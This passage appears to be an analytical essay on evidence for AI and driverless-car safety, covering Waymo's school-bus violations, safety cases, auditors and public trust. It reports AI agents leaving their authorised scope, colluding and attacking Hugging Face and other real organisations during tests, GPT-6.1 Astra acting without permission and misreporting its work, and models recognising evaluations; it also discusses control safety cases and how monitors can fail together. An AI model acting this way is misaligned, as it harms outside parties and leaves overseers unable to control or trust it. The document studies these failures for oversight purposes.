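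Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus with its stop arm out. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists no reports from the manufacturer but rates the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

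The Atlanta case also prompted the Austin school district in Texas to review footage from its bus cameras. By early December the district had found 20 violations since term began in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, the company decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update. After validating the fix, Waymo installed it on the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it planned to file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December covering 3,067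 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo said its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district's lawyer disputed that the problem was over, writing in a letter that five of the 19 violations then known had happened after Waymo's assurance of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars ran the old software until 17 November. But The Washington Times (2025) reports at least three violations after that date. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

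The August release may not have been the only cause. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of these happened before the release, undoing its effect could not have prevented similar violations.

A violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026) reports that a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but a test of the driving software alone would not have covered the assistant's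 mistake. A certificate for the whole taxi service would have to cover the people who advise the cars.

Waymo collected data on Austin's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise the buses' signals, but refused to suspend service during the hours when children travel to and from school. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. In a driverless fleet, ticketing one car does not change how the others drive, but all the cars run much the same software, so a successful fix can reach every car within days.

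On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had repaired the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

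Both statements could be true, and neither includes a failure rate. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo completed the fix, and schools were open for perhaps 35 of the following 50 weeks. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 21 after, most would have come after it, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6 per school week. Even so, continued violations disprove any claim that the cars always stay stopped.

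The lack of citations since March is more encouraging. Austin alone recorded 24 violations in about five months, so several months of school without any would be very unlikely if the rate had not changed. This comparison is valid only if schools kept checking their footage, police kept issuing tickets, and Waymo's cars kept meeting as many buses.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills, although they were authorised to act only within the test environment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. The report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly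 to find out how the evaluation would score them.

The agents influenced one another's decisions, so these figures do not mean that each agent has a 58% chance of leaving its scope. The attack is closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones. A developer who tests agents one at a time would learn little about what a group might do.

Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI found this out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

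Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

As part of its response, OpenAI built the scope test in which GPT-6 Astra committed no violations. Astra often acted outside its scope in AISI's simulated tests, however. OpenAI also disclosed other cases. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* mentions inappropriate contact with US and Australian government websites.

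On 20 September another OpenAI agent, a research model still in training, reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Detection in July had taken days, although this agent was easier to trace because OpenAI was monitoring the run. An automatic stop could have shortened the delay after the alert, but it would also interrupt some harmless runs.

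OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It later resumed training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cutting off access should prevent many repeats during training, but it does not show that the agent would stay within its scope if it had access again, and many customers' agents will have it.

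### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

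The new model was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain considers it hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its scope. One reason is that an agent that keeps trying has more chances to overstep than one that gives up.

Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in each of 1,000 tasks. An older version gives up on 900 and exceeds its scope in 10 of the other 100. A newer version gives up on only 100 and exceeds its scope in 45 of the other 900. The newer version is half as likely to exceed its scope when it carries on, but it does so more than four times as often overall. A developer who makes an agent more persistent must therefore also make it more careful to keep the overall rate of violations the same.

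OpenAI's decision is consistent with its promise after the GPT-4o episode to let bad behaviour block a release. But the press accounts don't give failure rates or the number of tests, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. They also cannot check the decision against experience, because customers never used the model. If a test wrongly leads a developer to withhold a good model, no incident will reveal the mistake.

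On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI says that the documents and spreadsheets it produces follow the user's directions more closely. An agent can do this and still exceed its scope, for example by formatting a spreadsheet exactly as requested but opening files it has no permission to read. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so even good results on scope tests would need support from records of real use.

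### Who found the failures, and when

| Case | Evidence before release | Who noticed first | Time until the developer stopped or fixed it | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Good test results, doubts from some experts | OpenAI, from early use and users' feedback | About 5 days | Rollback removed the faulty version |
| Waymo and school buses | No published results for the August release | Waymo's monitoring, followed by media and schools | 56 days from the first known case | Violations continued, though Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
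| Attack on Hugging Face | The failure happened during testing | Hugging Face | OpenAI traced it 7 days after the attack ended | Another OpenAI agent reached the internet during a training run in September |
| Agent that reached a chatbot | The failure happened during training | OpenAI's monitoring system | About 2 hours 45 minutes | Training resumed without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on scope and honesty | OpenAI's testers | OpenAI never released it | OpenAI released a successor in November |

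It is easy to say in hindsight that a test would have caught a fault, so it is fairer to ask whether anyone had identified the behaviour as important before release. OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy, and traffic law requires cars to stay stopped for school buses. Specific tests could probably have caught both failures, or at least the one that Waymo traced to its August release. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI tested the behaviour in question and found the fault in time.

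The wrong answer from Waymo's remote assistant was harder to foresee, because it depended on how a particular person responded on a busy road. The attack on Hugging Face was partly foreseeable, since OpenAI already had a rule that agents must keep to their scope, but testers would also have had to expect hundreds of supposedly separate agents to work together. Testing for such cooperation safely requires an environment that the agents cannot leave, and the test environment in this incident failed to contain them.

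Outsiders contributed most when they were harmed themselves. Hugging Face investigated an attack on its own systems, and Austin's schools had cameras on their buses because human drivers also pass them. Neither was monitoring AI for the developer. A failure that affects people without cameras or security staff may take much longer to discover.

### Counts without a denominator

Case reports give at best the number of failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025. Waymo's 19 violations amount to about one for every 350 citations, but this ratio is not a failure rate, because neither figure counts how often vehicles encountered school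 buses.

Whether that is better or worse than human driving depends on how often Waymo's cars meet stopped buses. If they accounted for 1 in 1,000 of all such encounters, their share of violations would be nearly three times their share of encounters. At 1 in 100, it would be less than a third. The fleet's two million miles a week are not a measure of these encounters, since most of those miles involve no school bus. Most of the 19 violations also happened before Waymo had finished installing the fix, so they could not refute its claim to be better than human drivers afterwards.

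The denominator is even harder to find for AI agents, because someone would have to read the tasks and count the ones that gave the agent a reason to act outside its scope.

### How many failures go unreported

The number of violations is uncertain too. Waymo counted 12 citations, while Austin's schools alone counted 24 violations over a longer period. Reuters reports six violations in Atlanta and Education Week reports nine. NHTSA may have the fullest list, but it treats its totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Companies have to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, but that requirement doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without crashing.

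Medicine has better estimates of under-reporting. In *Medical Devices: Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress later required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, reviews 37 studies of drug side effects. The median under-reporting rate was 94%. At that rate, each report would represent about 17 cases.

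Reporting is better when the harm is severe and doctors know what to look for. Thomas Verstraeten and colleagues estimated in *Enhancing Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2001) that about 47% of the bowel obstructions following RotaShield vaccination had reached the US reporting system. They used a method called capture–recapture, which compares two separate lists of the same kind of event. If one list has a cases, the other has b, and c cases appear on both, the estimated total is

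N = ab / c

For instance, Waymo's monitoring might find 30 violations in a city and the school cameras 20, with 12 on both lists. The cameras would then have caught 40% of Waymo's 30. If they caught 40% of all violations, the total would be 20 / 0.4, or 50. The two lists together contain only 38 different violations, so about 12 would be missing from both. This estimate is valid only if the lists are independent. If both systems tend to miss violations in poor light, for example, the true total will be higher than 50.

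Waymo and a school district could make this estimate by sharing dates and locations. A similar estimate for AI agents would be harder to make, because customers rarely keep their own list of an agent's failures.

Reports about medical AI are especially sparse. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports made to the FDA from 2010 to 2023. That is little more than one report per device on average, and most of the reports concerned a handful of devices. The reports do not show whether the other devices worked well or doctors failed to recognise the software's errors.

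### How publicity changes the count

A case in Atlanta prompted Austin's schools to search old footage for violations. Their count rose because of this search, not because the cars' behaviour changed. A district without cameras on its buses might have had just as many violations without recording any.

Publicity can produce a false trend in failure reports. If people report 6% of failures before a news story and 30% after it, reports will rise fivefold even if the failure rate stays the same. If interest later fades, the decline in reports could look like the effect of a repair.

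The AI Incident Database, a public collection described in Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Incidents by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), relies largely on news coverage. Journalists are more likely to write about a driverless car near schoolchildren than about an agent that reads the wrong folder. Testers can use the database to find failures to reproduce, but the number of entries about one kind of failure is a poor guide to how common it is.

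Counting published incidents can also make developers who investigate themselves look worse. Rai reports that OpenAI has been reviewing what its models did during past tests and has said it may find more incidents. A customer who compared developers by their number of disclosures might prefer one that had never done such a review.

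## Safety cases, outside auditors and public trust

Tests, audits, monitoring and incident records each support part of the claim that an agent stays within its authorised scope. A safety case combines this evidence into one structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic has adopted the UK AI Security Institute's definition, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. The operator writes the case and the regulator checks it for gaps.

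*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The development stage matters because agents have already done harm during testing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that a safety case applies to a given context, so, like a certificate, it needs a stated operating domain.

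### A safety case for authorised scope

The main claim in the running example is that, with 95% confidence, the agent acts outside its scope on at most 1 task in 10,000 within its operating domain. The claim depends on five sub-claims. The table gives the evidence for each and a finding that would defeat it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks are a random sample of what customers will ask | A procedure that draws tasks at random from customers' records | A kind of task or attack that the records do not contain |
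| The agent stayed within scope in 30,000 independent tasks | Graded test results | Near-copies among the tasks, or failed versions that the developer did not mention |
| The grader recognises violations | Known violations inserted among the test tasks | A kind of violation that nobody inserted |
| The agent behaves in use as it does in tests | Comparison of similar tasks in testing and in use | Signs that the agent recognises tests and acts differently |
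| Customers use the version that the developer tested | Records of weights, system prompts and tools | An unrecorded change to the model or the software around it |

The whole argument is less certain than any of its parts. If a reviewer thinks each of the five sub-claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 77% if they are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they are not. The 95% confidence in the main claim doesn't include this uncertainty, because it accounts only for sampling error.

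Some doubts are easy to allow for. If the grader catches only 60% of violations, 30,000 tasks with no recorded violation support an upper limit of 1 in 6,000 on the violation rate, rather than 1 in 10,000. The developer could make up the difference by testing 50,000 tasks instead.

The weakest step is the claim that the test tasks represent real use. Suppose 1% of customers' tasks are of a kind the test lacks, and the agent leaves its scope in 5% of them. Those tasks alone would produce 5 violations per 10,000 tasks, five times the limit, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested. The long-running model that OpenAI staff used in 2026,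 for example, failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered.

No argument can remove this weakness in advance, but the safety case can specify who will look for new kinds of task after release and what will happen to the certificate when someone finds one.

### What developers have produced

Anthropic's published examples are only sketches of possible arguments. The company estimates that a full safety case could take hundreds of pages. It considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and aims instead for an argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

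Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025) worked through a more detailed example in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. In it, a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company must not smuggle out confidential data. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, makes the agent try to steal data while the company's safeguards are running, and the company uses the results to estimate the risk in real use. The argument holds only if the red team drew out the agent's full abilities, the safeguards work at least as well in use as in the experiment, and the company extrapolates cautiously. The case supports a claim about the safeguards and does not assume that the agent is well behaved, so it could not certify that staying within scope is built into the agent.

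OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 29 September it published guidelines for this kind of training, but they do not require a safety case for a run to continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI describing safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and notes that the guidelines do not cover model deployment.

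Some of the guidelines would provide evidence for a case like the one above. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them, and tracking how often models recognise a test, with a threshold at which work must stop. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists pre-mortems, in which staff imagine in advance how a run could go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi doubts that all this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. thezvi would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it, and claims about built-in behaviour need the same rule.

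By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither is an outside reviewer.

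On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

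### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the best-known objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, so engineers should try to show that it is unsafe.

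Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, shortly after the manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway.

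One reply is that the Nimrod safety case was badly done, which does not discredit the method. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". Another reply is to change how the argument works. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, proposes that engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and gain confidence only by eliminating them. The last column of the table above and OpenAI's pre-mortems serve this purpose.

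Neither reply fully answers Leveson, because the team that lists the doubts also wants to release the product, and may omit doubts it cannot resolve. A separate team assigned to refute the argument would be a better safeguard. A developer could measure that team's performance by planting errors in a safety case and counting how many it finds, as researchers do with planted behaviours in models.

### When two tests share an error

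A safety case can also look stronger than it is because several pieces of its evidence share a weakness. Suppose a developer has two tests, each of which misses a serious fault in the agent 30% of the time. Both tests will miss the fault only 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but more often if they tend to fail in the same situations.

Now suppose both tests use the same grader, which cannot recognise the fault in 25% of cases. Both tests miss the fault in all of those cases. In the other 75%, each misses it about one time in 15 for reasons of its own, which brings its total to 30%. The chance that both miss it is therefore

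0.25 + 0.75 × (1/15)² ≈ 0.253

The table shows how likely the fault still is when every test comes back clean.

| Evidence | Chance of missing the fault | Remaining probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| One clean test | 30% | 7.0% |
| Two clean tests with independent errors | 9% | 2.2% |
| Two clean tests with the same grader | 25.3% | 6.0% |

With a shared grader, the second test reduces the probability by only one percentage point. The same happens if two tests draw their tasks from a single source that lacks the tasks that expose the fault.

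The repairs to the long-running model carry this risk because OpenAI based both its new tests and its replays on the same set of failures. Both may miss kinds of failure absent from that set, so good results on each would not be independent confirmations.

Safeguards can share errors too. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that others can help when one fails. But if a new version of a model stopped writing down its intention to cheat, pre-release tests and deployment monitoring that rely on the model's written reasoning would both get worse at once. During training and before deployment, OpenAI evaluates how easy its models are to monitor, which should give some warning.

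A developer can measure how often two tests miss the same faults by running both on models with planted faults. If each test misses 30 faults out of 100 and 9 of those are missed by both, their errors look independent. If both miss the same 25, the second test adds very little. The developer would then do better to replace the grader in one test with human reviewers, or draw that test's tasks from another source.

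### What outside auditors can see

An outside auditor can check whether a developer has overlooked these problems, but only with enough access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts and read answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's data, code, documents and internal test results.

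In the example, an auditor with black-box access could test only the agent's behaviour, and only on tasks the auditor had written. The auditor would need internal records to check how the developer sampled its tasks or how many failed versions it discarded. Yet *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that independent auditors typically have access only to public APIs.

That article summarises a paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues at 28 institutions. Brundage used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. A reader who knows an audit's level can tell whether it involved a week of testing or a year inside the company, although both might produce a report with no serious findings.

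The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation groups, has published a standard called AEF-1 for how evaluators should work. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, has described how it applies it:

- SecureBio asks for the model as customers will use it, and also for a version without safety filters or safety training.
- It discloses any funding from the developer and accepts none that depends on the results.
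- It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
- The developer may point out confidential business information, but cannot remove unfavourable findings.
- If SecureBio withholds something, it indicates whether this materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio also keeps some test tasks private and gives developers only summary results, so they cannot train a model on individual tasks. An auditor checking whether an agent stays within its authorised scope could follow most of these practices. Testing the agent in the finished product, and again without the product's safeguards, would show how much of its good behaviour is built in.

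These practices promote honest evaluation but do not set a pass mark. Two evaluators could follow AEF-1 and still disagree about whether an agent that leaves its scope on 1 task in 5,000 is acceptable. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) cites a definition of certification in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could supply common criteria, though developers would then help set the criteria for their own products.

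### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Many evaluation groups are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare these groups with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie prefer the example of TÜV, a German system of independent inspection. It began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers.

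Factories in Gujarat, India, chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues report that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers ran a field experiment to test a different system. For about half the factories in the study, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show that central payment would be enough without the rechecks.

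AI developers still choose their evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

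### What followed the promises of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has done more to carry this out. In October it gave office space, company computers and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

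| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact; the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio's position shows the limits of a voluntary standard. SecureBio normally publishes its own reports, but at the first level it needs Anthropic's approval to do so. The current review covers the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

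METR has much stronger rights. Anthropic cannot veto its findings and can demand only narrow redactions. But METR cannot see customer data, which makes it harder to audit whether agents stay within their authorised scope. The best evidence would come from a random sample of customers' tasks, which METR could not read. It would have to rely on Anthropic's sample, on Anthropic's internal use of its own agents, or on customers who agreed to share their records.

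The team's size is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He compares them with the teams of examiners permanently based in large banks. Krell's company sells security services, but his objection is reasonable. Six people could still thoroughly check one well-defined claim, such as Anthropic's account of how it sampled and graded 30,000 tasks.

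OpenAI's progress was slower and more contentious. In October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak led the work on the control safety case described above, and Balesni led a similar paper on models that scheme against their developers. Whichever account is right, the dispute could discourage other employees from speaking to auditors, who depend on staff to tell them which records to ask for.

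### Audit laws

The White House accord of September 2026 includes a voluntary pledge by six companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved before a release, but they decide how much outside assessment to use. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

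In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi reports that OpenAI wants a federal law, similar to the Illinois audit measure SB 315, that would replace state laws on the same risks. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, but the centre could not approve or block a release. A developer could therefore release a model that did badly in the evaluation.

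New York City's experience suggests that an audit law also needs a clear scope and active enforcement. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool falls under the law, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. A law on AI agents would have the same weakness if developers could decide which models it covered.

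### How engineered food lost public trust

Good evidence and independent auditors can justify trust in a system, but people may still distrust it, or trust a system that does not deserve it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a room and then staged a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot during the alarm, although it had just guided half of them badly.

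Genetically modified food is the opposite case. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", describes a technology that most scientists and policy elites consider safe, although some commentators warned that misuse could cause a global catastrophe. In surveys the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 88% of American scientists said genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults.

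From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a purée made from genetically engineered tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well. In March 1996 the government announced that a fatal brain disease had probably spread to people from cattle, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Later that year engineered soya arrived from the United States, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. By 1999 supermarkets were removing engineered ingredients, including the purée.

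Sentience Institute, a research group that has studied the history of genetically engineered food, found that safety incidents can damage public opinion of a technology even when they are unrelated to it, as a cattle disease did for engineered food. Similarly, a much-publicised failure of one developer's AI agent could reduce trust in another developer's well-tested product.

Breaking a condition of approval can also damage trust even when there is no clear evidence of harm. In 2000 American campaigners found StarLink, an engineered maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells, which led to large recalls. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink's protein had caused them. The maize had left its operating domain because the food supply chain did not keep animal feed separate from human food, and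 no test of the plant would have revealed that failure.

Sentience Institute also found concerns that engineered crops would concentrate control of the food system in fewer hands. More evidence that the food was safe to eat would not have resolved those concerns, just as certifying that an AI agent stays within its authorised scope would not reassure someone who fears losing a job to it. Support for medical biotechnology has consistently been higher than support for food biotechnology, perhaps because patients can see the benefit.

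An established regulator does not guarantee public confidence. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* recommends Australia's gene technology regulator as a model for AI, but reports that gene technology, like AI, raises concerns for more than 60% of the population. Concern might have been greater without the regulator, so this figure doesn't show that regulation failed.

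Fear of engineered food has since declined in Europe. Verfassungsblog (2026) cites a Eurobarometer survey in which very few consumers were afraid of it, but adds that they almost never encounter it. foodwatch (2025), which campaigns for labelling, says it is absent because consumers refuse to buy it. The low level of fear is therefore weak evidence that consumers trust engineered food.

### Whether labels change trust, and whether they should

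Sentience Institute reports that consumers in places with compulsory labels are more critical of engineered food. Labels may cause alarm, or critical populations may demand labels. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) made a better comparison in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*. Vermont briefly required labels in 2016, and opposition to engineered food there fell by 19% relative to the rest of the United States. The labels may have given people a sense of control. One small state over a short period cannot settle the question, but the result is evidence against the view that labels frighten people.

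Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about certification labels for AI in low-stakes and high-stakes uses. A label increased both trust and willingness to use the system, and had a larger effect when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about the system's performance. The survey described imaginary systems, so it could not test whether people placed their extra trust in the better ones.

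Evidence from websites suggests that certificates may not be a reliable sign of trustworthiness. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications* (2011) that sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to obtain, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. Developers of unreliable agents would have the same incentive to seek a lenient certificate.

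Labels can also reduce trust unfairly. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a person had written them.

An experiment on certified agents would have to measure whether users trust reliable agents more than unreliable ones, as well as average trust. Researchers could give people a reliable and an unreliable agent, attach accurate labels in some groups and misleading ones in others, and record how often users check each agent's work. A good label would lead users to check the unreliable agent more and the reliable one less. Researchers could also compare the words "certified safe" with a label that lists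 the version, the permitted tasks, the limit on failures and an expiry date.
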